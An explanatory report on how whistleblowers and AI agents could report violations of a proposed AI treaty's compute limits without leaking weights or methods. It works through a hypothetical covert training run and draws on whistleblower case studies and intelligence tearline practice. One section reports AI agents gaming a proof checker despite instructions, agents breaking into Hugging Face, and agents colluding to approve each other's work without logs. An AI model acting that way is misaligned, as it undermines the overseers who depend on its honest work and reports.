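# Reporting that an AI agreement was violated without leaking protected technical secrets

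## The agreement, the violation and the secrets at stake

An international agreement on AI development would commit states, and through them the companies on their territory, to limits on how they train and use AI models. One proposed limit caps the computation that may go into a single model. Verification means checking that the parties keep such limits. The verifier is the body that checks, such as an international agency or another state's inspectors, and the inspected party is the state or company being checked.

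A verifier will learn some things from people. An engineer or official may see and report a violation that no instrument has detected. That person is the reporter, or a whistleblower if they are an insider, and the report remains a tip until something corroborates it.

A reporter's best evidence is often what the inspected party has most reason to guard. Suppose a company trains a model larger than an agreement allows. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, would be among the strongest proof, but anyone who copies them has the model. Training code and logs are also good evidence, but a competitor could learn from them which methods worked. Weights, code, training data, algorithms and classified facts are protected secrets, which the inspected party may lawfully withhold.

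Advocates of strict limits on AI acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, and lists such leaks among the plan's drawbacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, observes that earlier verification methods had to avoid leaks that endangered national security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. The weights of a leading AI model could be both a national security secret and a trade secret.

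A violator can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse a check. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is weak if the check would expose the developer's weights, because an honest developer would refuse too. Refusal is much harder to justify when the check doesn't expose the weights.

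### What exists in December 2026

No publicly known agreement in force binds states to limit AI development and provides for verification. The closest thing is a set of talks between the United States and China. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Public reporting does not establish whether that round took place.

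The agenda and the leaders' statements fall well short of a verified limit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks recording that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the agreement. On 20 November, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*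 (2026) had no details of their content or timing.

In September, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The US-China incident channel serves a different purpose from violation reporting, because a government would use it to share what it has decided to disclose, while a report of a violation contains what a government, or a company under its protection, wants to hide. Protecting secrets is a concern even in the easier case of voluntary disclosure. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability would depend on how sensitive information is protected. He added that each government would first need domestic rules requiring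 its large AI companies to report serious incidents.

### What a verifier would have to check

There is no treaty to examine, so the design of reporting channels has to start from proposals. Baker and colleagues assume that each party first gives the verifier a declaration of its chips, sites and workloads. The verifier then has two tasks.

The verifier has two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of computing power are what the party claims and obey the rules. This means confirming that the declared models and their outputs came from the declared process, and that models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test. The second is to check that no large-scale use is missing from the declaration. The verifier has to account for everything that known data centres do, and satisfy itself that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered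 stock of chips. Undeclared compute therefore includes chips a party never listed as well as unlisted uses of chips it did list. A covert training run is training that a party hides from the verifier or disguises as a permitted workload.

Success at one task does not make up for failure at the other. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator who wants to avoid detection will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the chance of catching them is the chance at the weakest check. If three checks would each catch a violation nine times in ten and the fourth only twice in ten, such a violator would have a two in ten chance of being caught. They note that this rule of thumb ignores the possibility that a party splits its cheating into small pieces across several checks.

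They propose six layers of verification to cover both tasks: security features built into AI chips, taps on the data chips exchange, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. In their scheme, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and the layers back each other up.

The whistleblower layer consists of reports by insiders, though interviews draw on the same workforce. Its great advantage is that it needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on chips and devices to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and have precedents. If states reached an agreement soon, they would have to rely on people. An insider can also report a data centre unknown to the verifier, where it could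 not have installed a tap or a sensor.

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the layer would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Their assessment rests on published literature and 18 expert interviews, since nobody has run such a programme for an AI treaty. They also mean a narrow kind of whistleblowing, in which staff report on set matters and out of public view. A staff member who gave training code to the press might expose a violation, but would also do the damage that the inspected party feared when it signed.

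### An invented case: the customer site that trains a model

In a hypothetical case, a company declares a site with 20,000 AI chips and states that it uses them for inference (running finished models to answer customers' requests). For 90 days, the company secretly uses the chips to train a new model.

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total shows how much computing the run used. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that training achieves 40% of this peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

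20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The invented run is about 62 times the ban threshold. At 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, it would pass the approval threshold after 21 minutes and the ban threshold after about 35 hours. A reporting channel that takes two weeks to turn a tip into an inspection would therefore be far too slow to prevent the violation, but fast enough to stop five-sixths of the training.

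These limits are deliberately strict. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect negotiators to adjust the numbers. By the estimates they use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already above the threshold for their ban. Under a looser cap of, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, the invented run would be legal in size and the only violation would be the false declaration, so that is what a tip would have to establish.

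The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as the chips assumed here, and 16 of them at 40% utilisation would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The company in the example has 1,250 times as many, so it could not lawfully keep them outside monitored facilities and could only disguise what they do. Scher and colleagues start their monitoring of chips by establishing whether the chips run existing models or train new ones. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, the company has failed on both counts, because its chips were not doing the customer service it declared and it used a known site for undeclared training.

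A reporter could convey all of this without revealing the model's design. As a rough rule for standard language models, training compute equals six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the pieces of text from which the model learns. A total of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP fits a model with 500 billion weights and 21 trillion tokens, but it fits one with a trillion weights and half as many tokens equally well. A verifier who learns the total therefore knows that the company broke the limit but cannot work out the number of weights or tokens, let alone the code. A protected channel is conceivable only because a report of a violation can contain far less information than the files that prove it.

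### Three things that can leak

Baker and colleagues count any unauthorised access to sensitive information as a leak, even if the information never becomes public. They exempt narrow access that the parties have agreed on for verification. That definition suits technical secrets, but a channel for tips also has to protect the reporter and the timing of any inspection.

Secrets leak when a rival obtains weights, code or methods, or when the verifier obtains more of them than the agreement permits. The verifier and the rival may be the same country. Scher and colleagues give special weight to independent checks by the United States and China on each other, and these two states have the most to gain from each other's models. The damage cannot be reversed, because the inspected party cannot make a rival forget a method or delete every copy of a file.

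An identity leak happens when the inspected party learns who reported it. The reporter may lose a job or face prosecution, and the consequences could be worse if the violator is the state. The reporter's identity must stay secret for years after the inspection. A leak also affects people who have not yet reported, because they will judge the channel by what happened to the last person who used it.

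A tip-off happens when the violator learns of the tip before the inspectors arrive, even without learning who sent it. The company in the example could then halt the training, copy the weights to another site, delete the logs and put customers back on the chips, perhaps within hours. This kind of secrecy is badly needed, but only until the inspectors have secured the evidence.

The three protections conflict. Requiring reporters to first ask the company's lawyers what they may disclose protects the technical secrets but warns the violator. Leaving dates and job details out of a tip hides its author better but gives inspectors less to look for. Inspectors could visit ten data centres to conceal which one the tip concerned, but that would let foreign officials into nine more than necessary. Anyone who proposes a reporting channel to solve one of these problems has to show how it affects the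 other two.

### From observation to finding

In the invented case, an engineer at the site notices that the chips have run at full capacity for weeks despite little customer traffic. Whether people in her position would notice this and speak up is uncertain. If she does report it, a minimal-disclosure report would contain only the facts needed to establish or investigate a violation. Here, those are the site, the approximate number of chips, the period, and her claim that the chips are training a model. She also needs some evidence that makes the claim credible without handing over the training logs, and a way to send the report that neither her employer nor her government can monitor.

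Her report may go first to a cleared intermediary, a person or office authorized to see protected secrets, which passes on only a conclusion or a filtered version. If the tip holds up, a party to the agreement can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to investigate a suspected violation. The inspectors work under managed access, a set of agreed limits, such as covered equipment or closed rooms, that protect unrelated secrets. Data too sensitive for the inspectors to read can go to a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that the verifier and the inspected party secure together. Tests run on the data there, and people see only the results.

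The process ends with a finding, which may confirm the violation, clear the company or leave the matter unresolved. Punishment is a separate step. Baker and colleagues describe how, in the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A finding on the hypothetical site would have to persuade governments that had not seen the weights or the engineer.

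## Which insiders would notice a violation, and whether they would report it

Other people besides the engineer in the invented case would know something. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts are rough because the developers defined a contributor differently. The counts also leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as data centre builders and maintenance staff.

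### Who knows what

What these people know depends on their jobs and on the kind of violation. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about each kind. The last column of the table, which is inferred from those jobs, gives examples of what such people could tell a verifier without describing a model.

| Violation | Who would know | What they could report |
|---|---|---|
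| False declaration about a declared model or workload | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; officials who order or coordinate the deception; specialists who defeat the technical checks | Which declaration is false, and in what respect |
| Undeclared use of a known cluster | Researchers on the hidden work, or on permitted work altered to cover for it; officials; specialists who defeat the checks; staff who manage the cluster | The site, the dates, the number of chips in use, and whether they were training a model |
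| Hidden data centre | Researchers, officials and specialists as above; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; staff who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff | The location, the power supply, deliveries of chips, and the construction dates |

People who know of a false declaration usually know technical secrets as well. Suppose a company declares that a new model passed a safety test, but actually tested a weaker one. The engineers who ran the test would know this, but the company's electricians would not. Those engineers handle weights and code every day, so a careless report from one of them could reveal many secrets.

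Many of the people who build, wire, guard and finance a hidden data centre know no model secrets. If the 20,000 chips in the invented case each draw 700 watts, as an H100 can at full load, the chips alone need 14 megawatts. A power engineer who connects a supply of that size to an unmarked warehouse has information the verifier would want, but she has never seen the model, so her report could not leak its weights or methods. It might still reveal other protected facts, such as the location of a military site. She doesn't need to know that she has seen a violation, because the verifier can check whether the warehouse is on its list of declared sites.

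Undeclared use of a known cluster is harder to recognise, because the building, the chips and the electricity bill are all legitimate. The engineer in the invented case may not know what her employer told the verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the declarations that concern their own work. The company would load these declarations onto one computer. Representatives of both sides would be present while the employee read them, but would not be able to see the screen. She could then tell the verifier whether the declarations match what she knows.

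### What thirty past whistleblowers did

Nobody has data on how AI workers would behave under a treaty, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. (Baker is also the lead author of the RAND paper.) The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded up to 58 details about each case, such as the person's job, their motives and what happened to them afterwards. Where information was missing, they gave a range, counting every unknown case as a no for the low end and as a yes for the high end.

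At least 90% of the whistleblowers in the sample worked for the organisation that did wrong, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Hardly any saw only a fragment of it, which is a reason to worry about relying on builders and suppliers to report violations.

At least 87% of the thirty had a moral motive, usually alongside others. Grudges were a motive in at least 33% of cases and money in 27%, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them a reward. The main deterrents were the social consequences (at least 47%), fear of retaliation (at least 43%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (at least 40%).

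The fear was reasonable, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

The route these reports took would be dangerous under an AI agreement, because a first report to a manager could tip off the violator. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their own organisation, and at least 83% eventually reported to an outside party. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fast enough for a fraud that lasts three years, the median where the length was known, but it may be too slow for the invented training run, which is over in 90 days.

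Beri and Baker acknowledge the limits of their sample. It includes only people who tipped successfully, so it can't show how many others knew and kept quiet. It also includes only well-known cases, and they partly attribute the low share of anonymous reporters to this, because a named person may make a better news story. The sample is small, at thirty cases, and 73% of them happened in the United States, so it is a poor guide to secret programmes in authoritarian states.

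Beri and Baker point out that earlier studies, which did not select famous cases, also found that whistleblowers often act for moral reasons and tend to turn to outside bodies over time. Those findings are better supported than the figure for insiders, which may be high. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a large reward programme for reports of financial crime, says that 62% of its whistleblowers are insiders.

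### The chance of at least one report

The study leaves out the number that a verifier would most like to have, which is the probability that a person who knows of a violation will report it. Call this probability *p*, and suppose that *n* people know and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

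If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, with 200 people and about 18% with 20. It reaches 50% with 69 people. The chance is just as sensitive to *p* as to the number of people, so with 200 people and a *p* of 0.1%, it is also only about 18%. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the figure for AI workers.

The probability of reporting also has to specify a time period. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting within a year, spread evenly over the year, the chance that at least one of 200 people reports during the hypothetical 90-day training run is only about 39%. A later report could still expose the violation, but it would come too late to stop the training.

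A bigger problem is that people do not decide independently. Colleagues share an employer, a legal system and often the same fears. In a covert programme, they have also been chosen for their loyalty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state has screened its staff so well that none of them would ever report, and a 50% chance that the screening has failed and each person reports with probability 2%. Each person still has a 1% chance of reporting overall. If 200 people decided independently, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. Here the chance is only 49%, and adding people cannot raise it above 50%. For 20 people, it falls only from 18% to 17%.

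So a violation that takes a couple of hundred ordinarily recruited people would probably produce a report, though perhaps a late one, while a violation that a state confines to twenty hand-picked loyalists probably would not. These judgements rest on plausible numbers, and a different guess at *p* would change both.

### States that plan for whistleblowers

A determined state could divide the work so that few people understood the whole, and it could vet those few and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues accept that this could defeat a whistleblower programme. They suggest countermeasures such as training, financial rewards and asylum, but are unsure whether any of these would overcome a serious effort at secrecy.

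Vetted employees do sometimes blow the whistle. Intelligence was the most common industry in Beri and Baker's sample, with a fifth of the cases, including three at the US National Security Agency. These organisations screened their staff and restricted which secrets each employee could see. But a sample of successful whistleblowers can't show how many programmes never had one.

Hiding a violation also involves more people. If a treaty also uses technical checks, the violator needs people to defeat them, perhaps by finding a weakness in a chip, tampering with hardware on site or altering a chip's design before manufacture. An interviewee with experience of hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would by default know of a change to an existing design, because it has to pass several approvals and physical tests. A state that put a data centre under water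 to hide it from satellites might need help from one of the few companies that have built one, and that company's employees might learn of the violation too.

Compartments work better against some witnesses than others. A programme can hide a building's purpose from an electrician who works there, but he will still know the building exists. It could tell him that the site is a declared one, or that it belongs to the military and he must never mention it. The first story fails if he can ask the verifier whether the site is declared, but the second might keep him quiet for life.

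Research offers fewer such witnesses than construction does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how a verifier could check the ban on some kinds of AI research proposed in the draft agreement, of which Scher is also the lead author. He judges AI research harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few chips. He cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement would leave up to 16 unmonitored, so a small team could do some banned research on equipment it was allowed to own, without builders or suppliers noticing anything odd.

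Testing ideas at scale takes more computing, which a violator could do in secret data centres. Scher calls these the most difficult challenge for verification, since a violator could use them both for experiments and for running AI models that do research. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Insiders therefore matter most where technical checks are weakest, but a violator also has the most reason to choose its staff carefully there.

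A ban would leave fewer witnesses because fewer people would take part. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. People who knowingly join an illegal project are also less likely than average to report it. However, the project has to recruit, and anyone who turns down an offer knows that it exists. Scher gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of how many researchers can advance leading AI models, which is few enough that a verifier could try to make sure most of them know how to report such an offer.

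### Fewer people, more AI agents

Automation could reduce the number of witnesses even if nobody tries to keep the work secret. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already write code and run experiments. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. In the simple calculation, reducing the number of people needed for a training run from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a report from 87% to 18%.

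Automation would remove more witnesses to some violations than to others. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI engineers become fully automatable, including an organisation's leaders and the staff who build and maintain its data centres. A hidden site would therefore still have witnesses. But automation would remove most of the witnesses to a false declaration or a secret run on a known cluster, because the people who would notice these are researchers and engineers.

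AI agents might report violations in place of human insiders. Baker and colleagues raise the idea of requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove that training or never add it, but a person would have to decide to do that and carry it out, and that person might report the violation.

Experiments show that AI agents sometimes report misconduct. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave several models evidence of fraud and an email tool, and nearly all of them reported it to the authorities, according to Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*. Google DeepMind published a larger test in September 2026, in a paper led by Davide Paglieri, according to tbreak. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the system that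 checked the proofs, and the trick spread through a shared library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) reported that 62% of the agents never noticed the cheating, 14% cheated and 24% objected by auditing proofs, warning others, staging a boycott or complaining to the organisers. The complaints changed nothing because nobody monitored the complaint channel during the run, according to extracts from the paper quoted by skybrian in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*.

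The record is worse outside the laboratory. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was one of the investigators. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen sobre conductas* quoted George Ingebretsen as saying METR found that only five or six agents had considered reporting what was going on and that none did.

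Agents may be more forthcoming when asked directly. In an exploratory test in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents had learned to approve each other's work without seeing the required logs. When an auditor asked whether the partner had sent its log, no agent covered for its partner. If that held more widely, a verifier would do better to question a developer's agents than to wait for them to come forward, but the test used one model in an artificial game.

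Having many insiders gives less assurance that one will report a violation when they are AI agents than when they are people. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across instances of a model. A thousand copies with the same training and instructions might all report or all stay silent, much like a workforce that a state has screened for loyalty.

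Researchers have nevertheless begun to build channels for agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, set up the AI Contact Hotline for agents that can fetch web pages but do little else online. According to Cadena 3, the agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests. A second service, agenthotline.ai, takes reports from people and from agents with full internet access. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* put the number of reports from agents at three, two of them about the Hugging Face incident. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects to the whole approach. According to RBC-Ukraine, he worries that training agents to watch one another could lead to automated surveillance, and thinks developers should instead teach them good models of cooperation.

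These hotlines suit an agent that sees other agents misbehave without their owner's knowledge. In a covert training run, the owner is the violator and controls the agents' instructions and network, so it could cut the connection. An agent that did get a message out might also have access to the training code, and it could send the verifier the secrets that the agreement protects unless its developer had taught it what to leave out.

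## What a minimal-disclosure report says and what it leaves out

Suppose that the engineer in the invented case writes to the verifier on 10 April, 40 days into the training run. She has read the site's declaration, under the arrangement for employees that Baker and colleagues suggest, and she has never opened the model's code. Her report could be this short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Declared data centre 14, all four halls |
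| Period | From about 1 March; still going on 10 April |
| Scale | About 20,000 chips, nearly the whole site |
| False declaration | The March declaration lists only inference for customers. Most of the chips are training a model. |
| How I know | I saw this at work. The chips are almost fully loaded although customer traffic is low, and the power use of all four halls rises and falls in step, as in training. I have not seen the model or its code. |
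| What to check | Power and network records for all four halls since 1 March, against customer traffic on the same days |

The verifier needs each of these entries. Inspectors need the site to know where to go and the dates to know which records to request. They have to move faster if the training is still going on.

The verifier needs the number of chips to judge how serious the violation is, but an order of magnitude is enough. On the earlier assumptions, 20,000 chips perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 40 days, 28 times the limit above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training. Two hundred chips would perform 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft would allow for a new model if the run had approval. The draft sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model. The engineer doesn't need to know which kind of training she has seen, because 20,000 chips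 would exceed both limits within two days.

The entry on the false declaration turns an observation into an alleged violation. Some sites may train models lawfully, so if she reported only that this one was training a model, the verifier would still have to work out whether that was allowed.

Under "How I know", the engineer separates what she saw from what she concluded. She saw busy chips, few customers and a pattern in the power use. She concluded that the chips were being used for training, but she could be wrong, because the company might also keep them busy by running its own AI agents. A verifier who knows her reasons can test that alternative, and the last entry names records that would help. Baker and colleagues think that measurements such as power draw may distinguish training from inference, although they are too coarse to verify most rules alone. The entry also protects the company,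 since inspectors who know which records they want have less reason to open others.

The engineer leaves out the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), code, training data and weights, and the training recipe (the settings and the order of the steps). None of these affects whether the declaration is false. She can also leave out the model's purpose. Under the draft agreement, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

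### Counting what leaks

One way to limit such reports is to count bits. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Baker and colleagues apply this measure to automated tests that a verifier might run on a developer's secret files. At a minimum, such a test would output one bit, compliant or not, which leaves the verifier very little room to extract anything else, even if the developer can't see what the test checks.

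A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. The engineer's report has about 580 characters, or 580 bytes at one byte each, so the model is more than three billion times larger. If an agreement capped each report at one kilobyte, a thief would have to send two billion reports to smuggle out the weights. Compression would reduce that number, but not by nearly enough to make the theft practical.

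Capping a report's size does little to protect methods. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Mixture of experts, a widely used design, can be described in one 79-character sentence: divide the model into many parts and run each token through only a few of them. The idea is public, but if a developer had kept it secret, a report as short as the engineer's could have contained that sentence seven times. Baker and colleagues accept that even a few kilobytes of test output could leak algorithms or small amounts of data.

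Even one bit can be valuable to a rival. Scher cites reports from industry that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, so developers need larger, more expensive experiments to find the good ones. A rival with ten candidate methods and the money to test only one at scale would gain a great deal from learning whether a leading developer had used the seventh in a very large run, and that yes-or-no answer is one bit. A count of bits measures how much a channel can carry, but the harm depends on which question the contents answer.

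### Agreeing on the limits in advance

The limits must therefore cover subject matter as well as size. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party and the verifier jointly state in advance what counts as protected whistleblowing. Employees could give high-level descriptions of possible violations and any information that would help the verifier investigate. They could not transfer models, data or code digitally, except through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

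Under that wording, an employee who explains a secret method aloud has transferred no file, so whether she has broken the rules depends on what "high-level" means. A fixed form closes most of this gap by replacing a judgement about the level of detail with a list of permitted facts. The box for how the reporter knows still needs free text, so a secret is most likely to leak there. A cleared intermediary could read that box before passing it on.

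Baker and colleagues also propose that the parties agree on what the verifier may ask or tell an employee. The verifier might be allowed to ask whether a declaration matches what she has seen, for example, but not to ask anything about how the model works. The company could then learn from its own staff if the verifier was pressing them for secrets, which is a useful check when inspectors may come from a rival state. But the company would also learn what the verifier was asking about, and a new question about data centre 14 could be enough to warn it. The verifier would do better to ask everyone the same questions, whether or not it has received a tip.

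### What a short report still gives away

Anyone who knows the number of chips and the dates can estimate the size of the training run. If the invented run lasts 90 days, it uses about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% of the chips' peak performance and 7.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%. A rival who saw the engineer's report and guessed the length of the run would know the scale of the company's next model to within a factor of two.

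She could disclose less by writing "more than 10,000 chips for more than a month". If the chips ran at 40% of peak, that is at least 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ban's limit, so it still establishes a violation. It doesn't reveal whether the true total is ten times the limit or a hundred times. But inspectors would have less to compare with the records.

The loss of secrecy is tolerable at a declared site because the verifier already has the location and the number of chips, and the report adds only the dates and the real use. Baker and colleagues consider facts about who owns computing power much less sensitive than facts about how the owners use it, because a competitor gains little from knowing where a data centre is. An adversary might use the locations to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from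 telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

If a state classifies the existence of a hidden programme, even a report with no technical detail, such as "There is a training site in this valley", discloses the secret. Yet verifiers need this kind of report most, and Scher wants secure channels set up for it. The parties would have to agree from the start that nobody may lawfully withhold the existence of undeclared computing above a set size. Otherwise, the rules that protect secrets would let a state hide a violation by classifying it.

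### When the violation is an idea

A few numbers can describe a violation of a rule about computing, so the report can be short. Violations of research bans are harder to report because a reporter can hardly describe work on a forbidden method without describing some of the method.

Scher imagines an AI system that reviews a developer's code and outputs only what matters for compliance, such as the finding that the code "implements a novel training algorithm" and is therefore restricted research. Inspectors who read this learn that the developer has a new algorithm, which could interest a competitor, but they don't learn the algorithm itself.

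The draft agreement offers a way to report even less. It would restrict training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, so a reporter could state that a run uses an unlisted technique without naming it. The inspectors would then have to find the technique, which would be easier if they knew its category. The draft names seven kinds of method, including architectures, data curation and optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights during training), and adds a catch-all for the rest. Identifying one of these eight categories takes three bits of information and would save both the inspectors and a rival a great deal of searching. If the report named optimizers, for example, the rival could concentrate on those.

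How much a report has to reveal also depends on how negotiators write the rule. Under a ban on all unapproved research into general AI capabilities, a reporter could say only that such research was going on, although the verifier might then have to search a whole laboratory's work. Scher mentions that an agreement might also prohibit research into decentralised training, because it would undermine verification. Anyone who reports a violation of that rule has to name the topic, but the agreement already names it, so the report's new information is that this party is working on it.

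The reason for keeping the method out of the report changes too. A party has a weak claim to secrecy for research it promised not to do, but the verifier still wants to keep the method from spreading because other people could use it to break the agreement. Scher cites a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act, which classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default. If a reporter has to describe a banned method, the description belongs in a separate document with very few readers.

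### Writing for two audiences

Intelligence agencies have long written such separate documents. In the US, a tearline is a portion of a report that gives the substance of a more secret version without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set rules for tearlines in a September 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The facts and judgements in a tearline have to be consistent with the original report, so an agency may leave things out but may not change the meaning. The agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request for a tearline and at most 24 hours to answer an urgent one. If it refuses, it has to give reasons, and the requester can appeal.

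An AI agreement could borrow both the consistency rule and the deadlines. At the invented site, a day's delay adds about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to the run, and a week's adds nearly 5 × 10²⁴. But intelligence staff write tearlines with the full report in front of them and an established system of markings to follow. The engineer would have to write both versions alone and in secret, probably for the first time.

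In August 2019, a whistleblower who worked for US intelligence produced such a layered report. The whistleblower alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, in a phone call, to take actions that would help Trump's re-election. The complaint went to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), an internal watchdog. It consisted of a letter to the heads of two congressional committees and a separate classified appendix, as ICIG (2019) told the acting Director of National Intelligence. The whistleblower marked the complaint letter as unclassified when separated from its attachment. The House intelligence committee later released the complaint, and Tri States Public Radio (2019) published the letter's text.

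The complainant divided the material much as the engineer would have to. In the letter, they wrote that officials had moved the transcript of the call into a separate computer system for especially sensitive material. In the appendix, they named the White House directorate that managed the system and described what it normally held. Members of Congress could understand the allegation from the letter alone, and an investigator with the right clearance could learn from the appendix where to look. The complainant also admitted not knowing some details, such as which side had initiated the call.

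Despite the complaint's careful layout, the Director's office at first held it back, arguing that the law on such complaints did not cover the conduct of someone outside the intelligence agencies. Parties to an AI agreement could expect similar arguments about contractors, cloud customers or ministers unless their list of reportable violations makes clear whose conduct it covers.

### Whether anyone would act on six entries

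A short report is easy to dismiss. The company could say a disgruntled employee made it up, and a government that wants to avoid a quarrel might agree. A short report is also easy to fake, since anybody with a list of declared sites could fill in the form. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when the verifier can confirm an allegation independently. That would discourage people from lying for money, but it would not deter a competitor who wants inspectors sent to a rival's data centre.

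The 2019 case is some evidence that officials can take an allegation seriously without seeing the most sensitive document. ICIG had 14 days by law to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and concluded that it did. The complainant had not heard the call, and ICIG did not request the records of it, partly because it considered them unnecessary at that stage and partly because it expected long negotiations over access. It relied instead on the complainant's authorised access to the information, their expertise in the subject and other information gathered during its review. It found some signs of political bias on the complainant's part, but these did not change its conclusion.

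But the engineer's report is weaker than this comparison suggests. The complainant's letter contained seven pages of names, dates and meetings, and ICIG knew who wrote it. If the engineer stays anonymous, the verifier can't check her access or expertise, though an intermediary who knows her identity could vouch for both. Under ODNI's simple version of this for reports of domestic threats, the agency must label its source "potentially credible" if it has grounds to think so and "undetermined" if it doesn't have enough information. It must also add as much context as it can without exposing the source.

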